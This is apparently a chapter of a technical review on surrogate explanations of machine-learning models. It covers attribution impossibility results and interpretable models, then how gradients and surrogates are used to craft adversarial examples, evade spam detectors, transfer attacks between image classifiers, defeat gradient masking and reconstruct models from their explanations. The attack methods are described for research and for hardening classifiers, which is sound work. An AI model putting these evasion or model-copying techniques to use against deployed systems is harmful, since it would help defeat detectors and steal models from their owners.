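### Planted ground truth

For most targets, nobody knows the right explanation, because that would require knowing how the model reached its output. Testers can't judge an explanation by how plausible it looks, since a model may identify trains by the rails, and a faithful explanation would then mark the rails instead of the train. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a target with known workings, as Liu and Yang did when they planted flaws in clinical models.

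In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) used credit models made of explicit rules. Such a model rejects an applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. LIME's explanations of these rejections are also sets of conditions, such as "x1 > 5 and x2 < 3". Zhong et al. treated each explanation as a rule and applied it to other people. An explanation produces a false positive if it fits someone the model accepts.

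| Data set | False-positive rate of LIME explanations | False-positive rate of the model's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| FICO (credit risk) | 19.78% | 0% |
| German credit | 15.71% | 0% |
| Loan approval | 3.33% | 0% |

On the FICO data, the LIME explanations fitted about a fifth of the people whom the model accepted. This rate describes the explanations used together as a classifier, not the share of them that were wrong, so a few very broad ones could account for much of it. LIME is also meant to identify conditions that carry weight near one input, which need not be sufficient for a refusal. The figures are a good reason not to turn a local explanation into a general statement about who gets refused.

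Zhong and colleagues wanted lenders to be able to give true reasons without making their models easy to copy. Their method adds conditions to the rule that an applicant met. If the rule is "income below $5,000", the lender might tell a young applicant that it refused her because her income was below $5,000 and she was 20 or under. The lender refuses everyone who fits that description, so the false-positive rate is zero. The researchers call the explanation completely faithful because the lender could split its rule by age without changing any decision. Yet even with a false-positive rate of zero, the explanation would probably lead the applicant to conclude, wrongly, that her age had counted against her.

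### What the impossibility results rule out

Even an exact attribution computed from the target itself can mislead a reader about what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose two lenders consider only income. Both give an applicant earning €30,000 a 0.50 probability of acceptance, and both average 0.40 across all applicants. The Shapley value of her income is therefore +0.10 at both lenders. But a small raise could improve her chances at one lender and reduce them at the other, and a reader could not tell which from the Shapley values.

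Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

- The method is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on a set of comparison inputs.
- The method is *linear*, meaning that if f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

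Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that some comparison inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the target could be any function in a rich class. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition.

Take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near x, such as rising and falling. The theorem says that some models in the class behave in the first way, others behave in the second, and both receive the same score. The proof changes the function far from x until the score comes out as required, leaving its behaviour near x alone. Any rule for telling the two behaviours apart from the score alone must then satisfy

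sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly. Tossing a coin achieves the same.

The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

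Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. The theorem shows that a value near zero does not support this conclusion without further assumptions.

The theorem leaves several things standing. For a linear target, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Shapley values still correctly divide the difference between one output and the average, which is a different question from what a change would do. A user can also query the target directly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect sensitivity to a single feature with a probability of at least

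1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies, and L is the steepest slope the target can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query succeeds with a probability of 0.4, so five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detection.

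An investigator who wants to know whether €5,000 more income would change a decision should query the target model directly. A surrogate is more useful when the investigator does not yet know which of many features to test.

### Using interpretable models instead

Rudin thinks that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. She first argues that an explanation cannot match its target everywhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Vidal and colleagues provide an exception by extracting trees that match random forests everywhere, though many of these trees are too large to read. Moreover, a perfect copy makes the original unnecessary only for someone who has the power to replace it.

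She then argues that an explanation that agrees with its target 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that users who cannot tell when it is wrong can never trust it. This is too pessimistic about outputs, because anyone who can query the target can compare its output with the surrogate's on the case at hand and reject the explanation if the two differ.

Rudin's next premise, that a surrogate can agree with the target and still use completely different features, is harder to answer. The reminder letters are an example, and comparing outputs on ordinary records will not reveal the difference. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The lender's surrogate would be harmless under either name, because the lender does refuse nearly everyone who has received a letter.

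The argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin argues that they usually are when the data consist of meaningful features. In Broward County, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 contest on the FICO data, readable models performed as well as black boxes. As a reason, she suggests that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. The same abundance is a problem for surrogates, because several readable ones may fit the target's outputs equally well while relying on different features.

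This premise has less support outside tabular data. For images, Rudin describes a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical heads or feathers. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were derived from. Nobody has built a readable model that can do the work of a commercial chatbot.

Rudin suggests two possible laws based on these premises. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The other would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

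Both proposals are for people who build, buy or regulate models. An outside auditor cannot choose the model, and neither could the Austrian customer who was refused a telephone contract because of her credit score. They can use a surrogate, query the target directly if they have access, or do without an explanation. That is a reason to use surrogates, but a surrogate may still rely on the wrong features, and only further queries to the target can show whether it does.

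Auditors who have data on outcomes can also use Rudin's argument. They can fit a readable model to those outcomes and compare its accuracy with the black box's. If the two are equally accurate, the owner has to justify using a model that nobody outside the company can inspect.

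## Deriving adversarial examples from a surrogate

The gradient used to explain a classifier's output also indicates how to change the input to alter that output. Researchers use it to test how easily a classifier fails, and with a surrogate they can do this without access to the target's weights.

### From explanation to attack

Suppose a classifier gives an input x0 a score f_c(x0) for its correct class c, and w is the gradient of that score. For a small change δ,

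f_c(x0 + δ) ≈ f_c(x0) + w·δ.

The entries of w explain a prediction by showing which features matter. An attacker uses w to find the small change δ that makes w·δ as negative as possible, and the best δ depends on how "small" is defined. The table uses two features with w = (0.4, −0.3).

| Limit on the change | Best change δ | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No feature changes by more than 0.1 | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.07 |
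| The change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.1 | (−0.08, +0.06) | 0.05 |
| The absolute changes sum to at most 0.1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.04 |

If the change to each feature is limited to ε, the best change is −ε·sign(w), which depends on the signs of the attributions but not their sizes. If the total size of the changes is limited instead, the whole change goes to the feature that an explanation would rank first.

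Attacks on images often limit each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the best-known one, the *fast gradient sign method*, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step that raises the classifier's loss J:

x* = x0 + ε·sign(∇J).

The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, J = −log f_c(x). By the chain rule its gradient is

∇J = −(1/f_c)·∇f_c = −w/f_c.

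Because f_c is a positive probability, dividing by it changes the length of the vector but not the signs of its entries. The step is therefore −ε·sign(w), which moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight in the explanation. Liu and colleagues give this derivation in their 2020 survey of attacks and explanations. To push the input towards a chosen wrong class instead, an attacker adds ε times the sign of that class's gradient.

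The step has a large effect because an image has many pixels. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and every gradient entry has a size of 0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 784 × 0.001, or about 0.78. If the directions were random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.03, up or down.

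This calculation treats the network as linear over the whole step, but real networks are not. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made up of many linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. The output was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The step can still succeed if the score falls overall.

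More elaborate explanations also have counterparts among attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest reversing SmoothGrad's averaged gradient. They also compare integrated gradients to attacks that follow a path by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

Developers defend against these attacks with *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. To a first approximation, the sign step raises the loss by ε·Σ|∂J/∂x_i|, so training against it penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Like the lasso's penalty on weights, this pushes many entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this implicit penalty to explain why gradient explanations of such networks highlight only a few pixels. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency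 Map Interpretability* (2019) found that the gradients of more robust networks resemble the input image more closely, especially when the network is nearly linear. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a sensible-looking explanation does not guarantee a robust model.

### The same step without the target's gradient

With black-box access, the tester fits a surrogate g to the target's outputs, computes its gradient v at x0, and applies the change δ = −ε·sign(v) to the target. The target's own tangent predicts the result:

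f_c(x0 + δ) ≈ f_c(x0) − ε·Σ_i w_i·sign(v_i).

Each feature for which v has the correct sign lowers the score by ε·|w_i|, and each feature with the wrong sign raises it by ε·|w_i|. If the correct signs account for a share a of the total Σ|w_i|, the score falls by 2a − 1 times as much as it would with the true gradient. In the digit example, a surrogate with 60% of the signs right would lower the score by about 0.16, over five times the typical effect of random signs. This is a fifth of the fall the true gradient would produce, even though a surrogate with 40% of its signs wrong would be of little use as an explanation.

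Liu and colleagues call methods of this kind "distillation-based" and see two advantages in them. The methods work on any target, and a surrogate fitted to a whole neighbourhood is smoother than the target, so a single step based on the surrogate may work better than one that follows the target's noisy gradient. The drawback is the computation needed to fit a new local surrogate for every example.

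Researchers use the surrogate in three ways:

- They follow its gradient, as above.
- They use its attributions to choose which features to change.
- They use its attributions to decide where to search, and query the target to find the change itself.

### Substitute models

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the gradient of a global student, which they call a substitute, to craft adversarial examples. Their main target was a classifier for MNIST's handwritten digits. The online service MetaMind had trained it for them, and it returned only labels.

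They began with 150 test images, or in a second trial with 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. In each round they obtained the target's label for every image, trained the student on these labels, and added a changed copy of each image x to the set:

x + λ·sign(∇g_c(x)),

where c is the label the target gave and λ is a step size, here 0.1. This is the sign step again, but its purpose is to choose queries. It produces images in directions where the student's output changes fast, so the target's labels help to locate the boundaries between classes. Random noise images did not work as queries, because the student learned nothing from them. The set doubles each round, so 100 drawn digits become 6,400 images after six rounds.

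The finished students had accuracies of only 81% and 67%, but the target misclassified 84% and 79% of the adversarial examples made with them at the largest change tested. With traffic signs, examples from a student with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from students with 71% accuracy. An attack needs the student's gradient to have the right signs, and accuracy is a poor predictor of that.

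Papernot and colleagues therefore compared the signs of the student's and target's gradients directly, using a target whose gradient they could compute. For each pixel, they counted how often both gradients were positive and compared this with the number expected if the gradients were unrelated. The resulting chi-square scores were above 61,000 for all nine students, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digits are. The score shows that the gradients are related but does not predict how well an attack will work, since the student with the lowest score produced the examples that transferred best.

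### Choosing features and narrowing the search

Papernot and colleagues also tested a method that changes a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little. To turn an image into class t, it ranks each pixel i by

(∂g_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂g_j/∂x_i|,

and ignores pixels for which a brighter value would lower the score of t or raise the combined score of the other classes. If the outputs are probabilities, they sum to one, so the second factor equals the size of the first. The ranking is then the same as the one a plain gradient explanation of class t would give among the pixels that favour it.

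An attacker can also use Shapley values to choose which pixels to change. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, change only pixels with large Shapley values, each by an amount proportional to its value. A Shapley value does not generally show how changing a feature would affect the model's output, so the attack relies on a pattern they observed in four image collections. Very bright and very dark pixels tended to have large Shapley values, while pixels of medium brightness had values near zero. Moving a very bright or very dark pixel towards medium brightness therefore tends to remove its influence.

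Mollard and colleagues' attack caused more errors than the fast gradient sign method on three of the four collections. This is weak evidence that it is better, because they set the strength of the two attacks by judging how visible the changes were. They describe the attack as white-box, although methods such as Kernel SHAP can estimate Shapley values from queries alone.

A surrogate can also save queries when the tester estimates the gradient from the target itself. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ECLIPSE that does this. Its stand-in is a proxy in the sense used here, because it is trained for a similar task and not on the target's answers. In the experiments, the target was the image network ResNet152V2, the proxy was a DenseNet201, and the goal was to make the target classify pictures of cats as dogs.

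ECLIPSE computes a Grad-CAM heatmap on the proxy, which marks the regions that matter to the proxy's classification. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick some pixels inside the marked region, change each one separately, and record how the target's confidence in "dog" changes.
2. Blur these measurements, so that neighbouring pixels that were not tested also receive an estimate.
3. Change the picture in the direction of the blurred estimate, and keep the new version if the target's confidence in "dog" has risen.

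The region starts as the whole image and shrinks towards the hottest parts of the heatmap. If it becomes too small, or if the search has already tried most of its pixels, it resets to the whole image.

The median attack needed 8,125 queries with the heatmap and 9,880 without it, a saving of 18%. Blurring saved more, since removing it raised the median to 12,870. The heatmap's benefit is modest compared with the variation between pictures, which had an interquartile range of over 11,000 queries.

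ECLIPSE depends less on its surrogate than a substitute attack does. If the surrogate's gradient has the wrong signs, a substitute attack moves the input in the wrong direction. An inaccurate heatmap in ECLIPSE only wastes queries on unimportant pixels, because the target's outputs determine the direction of every step.

### Why tree ensembles can be tested

A tree ensemble's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Even a tester with full access to the model therefore cannot apply the fast gradient sign method to it directly.

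A surrogate provides a slope because it is fitted to outputs from many points. Suppose ten trees vote on whether an account is a spammer. The first votes "spam" at 1 link per day, the second at 2, and so on up to 10. An account that averages 5.5 links per day receives five votes and a score of 0.5. The score is the same at 5.4 and 5.6 links, so the gradient is zero. But a straight line fitted to the scores between 0 and 11 links has a slope of about 0.1 per link, which correctly shows that posting fewer links would lower the score.

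The target therefore does not have to be differentiable as long as the surrogate is, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. But decision trees are harder to copy than smoother models. With the same training method, Papernot and colleagues' surrogates matched a decision tree's labels on about 63% of test digits, compared with 78% to 82% for four other kinds of model. Even so, when Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared transfer between several kinds of digit classifier in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), they found decision trees the most vulnerable.

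### Hardening spam detectors

Liu, Yang and Hu (2018), in *Adversarial Detection with Model Interpretation*, used local surrogates to find the weaknesses of spam detectors and then retrained the detectors. They used two public data sets, one of 41,499 Twitter users with 28 features each and one of 16,941 Yelp reviewers with 16 features each. They trained five detectors on each data set: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network and an ensemble. They assumed that the tester knows the detector, but their surrogates use only its outputs.

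The attack started from known spammers that the detector was least sure about, since these lie closest to the boundary. It drew random samples around each account and fitted a lasso regression, the surrogate, to the detector's outputs. Because the accounts were near the boundary, the samples included both "spam" and "not spam"; with only one label, the regression would have had no slope to find. The attack then changed each account's features within a fixed Euclidean distance to minimise the surrogate's spam score.

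For retraining, they labelled the changed accounts as spam and gave them the same weight in the loss as the original data. The table shows the average rate at which the five retrained Twitter detectors recognised new adversarial examples. The "trial and error" method tries combinations of changes until the detector fails.

| Examples used for retraining | Tested on surrogate examples | Tested on gradient descent | Tested on trial and error | Tested on fast gradient sign |
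|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 75% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| Gradient descent | 66% | 68% | 87% | 93% |
| Trial and error | 62% | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| Fast gradient sign | 46% | 75% | 82% | 78% |

Retraining on the surrogate's examples gave the best protection in three of the four tests and was one point behind in the other. Detectors retrained on fast gradient sign examples recognised fewer than half of the surrogate's examples. The advantage was less consistent on Yelp, where retraining on surrogate examples gave 92% against the surrogate attack but 83% against trial and error. Retraining on trial-and-error examples gave 91% against trial and error. The comparison also somewhat favours the surrogate, because the two gradient methods had to attack a neural copy of the forest and the ensemble.

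The retrained detectors caught more of the original spammers but also flagged more innocent users. This was clearest for the neural network on Yelp, whose recall (the share of spammers it caught) rose from 88% to 92%, while the share of innocent reviewers among those it flagged rose from 6% to 14%. No detector's F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, changed by more than 0.023.

Some features are harder for a spammer to change than others. Liu, Yang and Hu estimated how hard each one was from the spammers near the boundary, assuming that many of them had already tried to look normal. If these spammers' average for a feature had shifted from that of other spammers towards that of normal users, they treated the feature as easy to change, and easier the larger the shift. If the average had shifted the other way, they treated the feature as impossible to change.

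With a linear surrogate and a fixed total budget, the best change alters only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost. Changing a feature with a weight of 0.4 and a cost of 2 lowers the score by 0.2 per unit of budget, while changing one with a weight of 0.3 and a cost of 1 lowers it by 0.3. On Twitter, nearly all the examples changed the same feature, the rate of change in the number of users an account follows. The detectors relied on this feature heavily even though accounts could easily alter it.

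Twitter detectors retrained on examples made without regard to cost recognised 43% of the cost-aware ones, compared with 79% after retraining on cost-aware examples. Liu, Yang and Hu also tried a Parzen window surrogate, like the one Baehrens and colleagues used for irises. Its examples usually fooled the detectors less often than the lasso's, but they changed a wider range of features. On Yelp, retraining on them gave slightly better protection against all three cost-limited attacks than retraining on the lasso's.

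### Copying a model from its explanations

A company that publishes explanations gives outsiders more information for building a surrogate. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies a service that returns the gradient along with each output. For a linear model, one gradient is the complete list of weights. Logistic regression without a constant term has output f = σ(w·x), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability, and its gradient is f·(1 − f)·w. Dividing the gradient by f·(1 − f) gives w exactly. For images with 784 pixels, this takes one query instead of the 784 needed with outputs alone.

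They also proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of h units, where

f(x) = Σ_i w_i · max(A_i·x, 0).

Each unit is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of w_i·A_i over the units that are on. The gradient stays constant until x crosses a boundary where a unit switches, then jumps by that unit's w_i·A_i, up to sign. The algorithm moves along a random line and finds each jump by binary search. A second step determines the signs. If the vectors A_i are linearly independent, the number of queries grows in proportion to h·log h and does not depend on the number of input features d. If queries returned ordinary outputs instead of gradients, the number needed would grow at least in proportion to d·h.

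For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a student to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. On MNIST, a student of a convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Much of the reduction comes from gradients containing at least one number per pixel, while an ordinary answer contains only ten probabilities. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made practically no difference, so a service cannot protect its model just by smoothing the explanations it returns.

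Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 13 studies of copying with the help of explanations. Other kinds of explanation also help, though not everywhere:

- *Counterfactuals* show a nearby input that would have received a different decision, and so reveal where the boundary lies. With 1,000 queries, a surrogate reached about 93% fidelity on the Adult census data. If the counterfactual is always the closest possible one, an algorithm can recover some decision trees and random forests exactly.
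- LIME and SHAP scores show which features to vary in the next query. In one study, 100 queries were enough to copy a logistic regression for breast cancer closely, but scores for single pixels did not help with images.
- Gradients reduced the queries needed to copy an image classifier to 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, which is still a very large number.

The studies are hard to compare because many change the query strategy or the student model along with the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing the same attacker with and without explanations, with everything else fixed. They also want researchers to report how they counted queries, since a single SHAP explanation may require the service to run its model many times.

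Withholding explanations does not remove the risk entirely. An outsider can fit a surrogate, compute explanations from it, and use them to train a better copy. One study found that this preserved part of the advantage of having the original model's explanations. Adding noise has had mixed results. Generating counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what they reveal about individual records, reduced the copies' fidelity to roughly the level reached without counterfactuals. In another study, simple changes to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

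This creates a conflict for firms that sell credit scores, such as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court's press release in that firm's case mentioned an alternative to providing a formula, and that alternative amounts to a counterfactual. One counterfactual reveals little about the model, but someone who could request thousands of them might be able to reconstruct it.

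## Comparison with white-box gradient attacks

An attacker who has the target's weights can compute its gradient and needs no surrogate. Comparing this white-box attack with a surrogate-based one shows how much an attacker loses by working from a surrogate.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign step treats the target as linear over the whole change. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), the standard white-box attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

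x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α·sign(∇J(x_t)) ).

J is the target's loss and α is the step size. Clipping moves any feature more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) gives the usual step size as ε divided by the number of steps.

Suppose a classifier is right whenever the score s = 0.5 − 2·x1 + x2·(1 − 12·x1) is positive. The input is (0, 0), and each feature may change by at most 0.3. The gradient there is (−2, 1), so a single full step against its sign leads to (0.3, −0.3), where the score rises to 0.68. Three steps of 0.1, with the gradient recomputed before each, lead to (0.1, −0.1), (0.2, 0) and (0.3, 0.1), and the score falls to 0.32, 0.10 and −0.36. The three-step attack succeeds because the second entry of the gradient changes sign after the first step, and recomputing the gradient corrects the direction.

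The gain from taking more steps is just as clear on real networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked the image classifier ResNet-50, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. One step caused errors on 49.2% of images, and ten steps caused errors on 99.6%. The ten steps required ten passes of backpropagation.

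### What a surrogate's error costs

Suppose the correct class leads by a margin that is linear in the features, with weights w = (3, −2, 1, 0.5), and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. A white-box attacker knows the sign of every weight and can reduce the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.65. An attacker whose surrogate has the third sign wrong reduces it by 0.1 × (3 + 2 − 1 + 0.5) = 0.45. If the margin is 0.5, only the white-box attack succeeds.

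The surrogate attack would still work with larger changes. Crossing the margin takes a change of 0.077 per feature with the true signs and 0.111 with the surrogate's signs, or 44% more. An attacker can therefore compensate for a poor surrogate by changing the input more, but people are then more likely to notice.

If the limit applies to the Euclidean length r of the whole change, a step along the surrogate's gradient v lowers the score by

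r · ‖w‖ · cos(w, v),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the target's gradient and cos(w, v) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A surrogate with v = (3, −2, −1, 0.5) has a cosine of 0.86, so its change must be 1.16 times as long as the white-box one. At a cosine of 0.1 the change must be ten times as long, provided the target stays roughly linear over that distance. Even 0.1 is far better than chance, because a random direction in an image with 150,528 colour values typically has a cosine of about 0.003.

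The formula also helps explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, name two main factors, the target's own vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate. The length ‖w‖ captures the target's vulnerability, since even a badly aligned attack can succeed against a target with a steep gradient. Complexity matters because the gradient of a very irregular surrogate changes greatly from one point to the next, so its direction at any single point is a poor guide to the target's.

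### Transfer between image classifiers

Most recent research on transfer uses surrogates trained separately on the same labelled images as the target, so the attack needs no queries. Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with many published methods and tested them on other networks, using the same 1,000 images and perturbation limit of 16/255 for every method. The table gives the percentage of examples that each network misclassified.

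| Method | ResNet-50 itself (white-box) | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 40.0 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 39.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 |

Plain iteration makes the attack much stronger on ResNet-50 but weaker on the other models, because the extra steps exploit details that only ResNet-50 has. Momentum, which adds earlier gradients to the current one, partly prevents this. MEF searches for regions where the loss also stays high for neighbouring images. OPS computes gradients under many image transformations and random perturbations. Wang and colleagues conclude that using gradients from several neighbouring points helps attacks transfer, much as SmoothGrad's averaging improves explanations.

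Using several surrogates helps for a similar reason. When the researchers attacked four convolutional networks at once with the momentum method, the success rate against the transformer rose from 14.5% to 32.2%. They also found that several newer methods did no better than older ones under equal conditions, which suggests that the original evaluations of the newer methods used weak baselines.

The last column includes every wrong answer, even those the network would have given without an attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 built by Awad and colleagues misclassified 39% of unaltered photographs. If the network in the benchmark is similar, almost all of the 39.7% for plain iteration is ordinary error, and OPS raises the error rate by about 21 percentage points over that of unaltered photographs.

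*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a generative model. With ResNet-50 as the proxy, it reports an average success rate of 89.9% across convolutional and transformer targets, 6.5 points above the best alternative tested. So an attacker can now fool most undefended classifiers without any queries, if changes of this size are acceptable.

Making the target choose a particular wrong class is harder. The best of nine image-transformation methods had a success rate of 100% on ResNet-50, 41.5% on the transformer and 0.2% on the adversarially trained network.

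### Robust targets and robust proxies

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, used a stricter limit of 4/255 and counted only the answers that the attack changed. Their white-box yardstick was AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. The table compares it with four black-box attacks:

- Square makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that the target's answers favour. It uses no proxy.
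- TREMBA trains a generator on proxies, then uses queries to search the generator's compact input space.
- BASES attacks ten proxies together and adjusts their weights according to the target's answers.
- LGV trains a proxy a little further, saves several versions and attacks them in turn, without queries.

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
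| AutoAttack (white-box) | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Proxy-based attacks were the most effective black-box attacks on the undefended network but were nearly useless on the defended ones. White-box attacks remained far more successful. Swin-L, a large transformer, was among the most robust image classifiers on the public leaderboard RobustBench.

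All the proxies in the table were trained in the standard way. When Djilani and colleagues replaced them with adversarially trained ones, the success rate of BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. The average increase across attacks and robust targets was 6.4 percentage points. Against the undefended ResNet-50, the same replacement lowered success rates by an average of 35 points, and BASES fell from 81.1% to 17.9%.

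Gradient alignment helps to explain this pattern. The researchers computed the gradients of proxies and targets on 1,000 photographs and measured the cosine between them. The gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust proxies than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes differed greatly. They attribute this to the many weaknesses that ordinary networks share and adversarial training removes. An attack on a robust proxy has to exploit the weaknesses that remain, which other robust networks are likely to share. Adversarial training also shrinks the target's gradient, so an attack from an ordinary proxy is weakened by both a smaller ‖w‖ and a lower cosine.

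Awad and colleagues obtained a different result for undefended targets. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and tested how well attacks transferred among some of these models and their standard, undefended versions, using 2,000 photographs. Standard targets were 32.9% accurate on examples from standard proxies and 26.6% accurate on examples from adversarially trained proxies. For adversarially trained targets, the accuracies were 48.1% and 13.2%, respectively.

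The two studies' results agree for robust targets but differ for ordinary ones, probably because their proxies were not equally robust. Awad and colleagues trained their proxies to resist changes of at most 2/255 and attacked with 16/255, whereas Djilani and colleagues used highly robust proxies and attacked with 4/255. A little adversarial training may smooth a proxy's gradient without making its weaknesses very different from those of ordinary networks. Neither study varied both the proxy's robustness and the attack size, so this remains a conjecture.

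Awad and colleagues used integrated gradients to investigate why their proxies transferred so well. For a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Changes that disrupt the animal's shape should mislead more networks than changes to the texture one network relies on. The evidence is only a handful of pictures, which illustrate this idea but don't establish it.

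### Masked gradients

A defence can make the gradient useless without making the model harder to fool. Suppose a classifier chooses class A whenever a score s is positive and outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If its owner multiplies s by 1,000, every decision stays the same, so every adversarial example still works. But for an input whose original score was 1, the probability now rounds to 1 and the computed gradient is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

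A student fitted to the classifier's labels is smoother, and its gradient points towards the boundary, so the black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attack failed. A white-box attacker who notices the multiplication can also succeed by differentiating s instead of the probability.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three causes of such masking and a remedy for each. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, summarise them:

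- Shattered gradients come from steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient, which amounts to a surrogate for one part of the target.
- Random gradients come from defences that alter the input at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from extreme values, as in the example. The attacker rewrites the calculation in a more stable form.

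Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, including a single-step attack that beats an iterative one and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Naseer and colleagues argue that these checks miss some cases. They studied *label smoothing*, which trains a network to spread some probability over the wrong classes. At their strongest setting, the network learned to give the correct class a probability of only 25%.

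They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using single-step adversarial examples that began from a large random change. Adding label smoothing, with no other change, raised the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to about 75%. The loss had become flat near the training images, so PGD had little gradient to follow, but adversarial examples still existed farther out. The effect was much smaller with ten-step training examples.

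A proxy with useful gradients can supply the direction that the target's gradient lacks. Transferring the proxy's adversarial examples works less well, because they also contain noise specific to the proxy. Naseer and colleagues instead attack the target with its own gradient and add guidance from the proxy. One part of their loss pushes the target's raw scores in the direction the proxy's scores move, and another rescales the target's scores so that the usual loss has a useful gradient again. The attack greatly reduced the measured robustness of two published defences that generally pass the checks of Athalye and colleagues.

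This guided attack still needs the target's weights, so it does not show that black-box access is better. Naseer and colleagues also report that AutoAttack, which uses no proxy but includes a gradient-free search, performs about as well but needs more computation. A smooth surrogate is therefore one of several ways to detect masking, and a well-designed white-box test can work without one.

### Attacks that use queries

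A black-box attacker can also query the target about each input under attack. The number of queries needed depends mainly on whether the target returns probabilities and whether the attacker has a proxy.

| Attack | Information used | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Target's weights | None |
| Transfer from a proxy | Proxy's weights | None |
| ZOO (2017) | Target's probabilities | Hundreds of thousands |
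| Later probability-based attacks | Target's probabilities | Under 1,000 |
| First label-only attacks | Target's labels | About a million |
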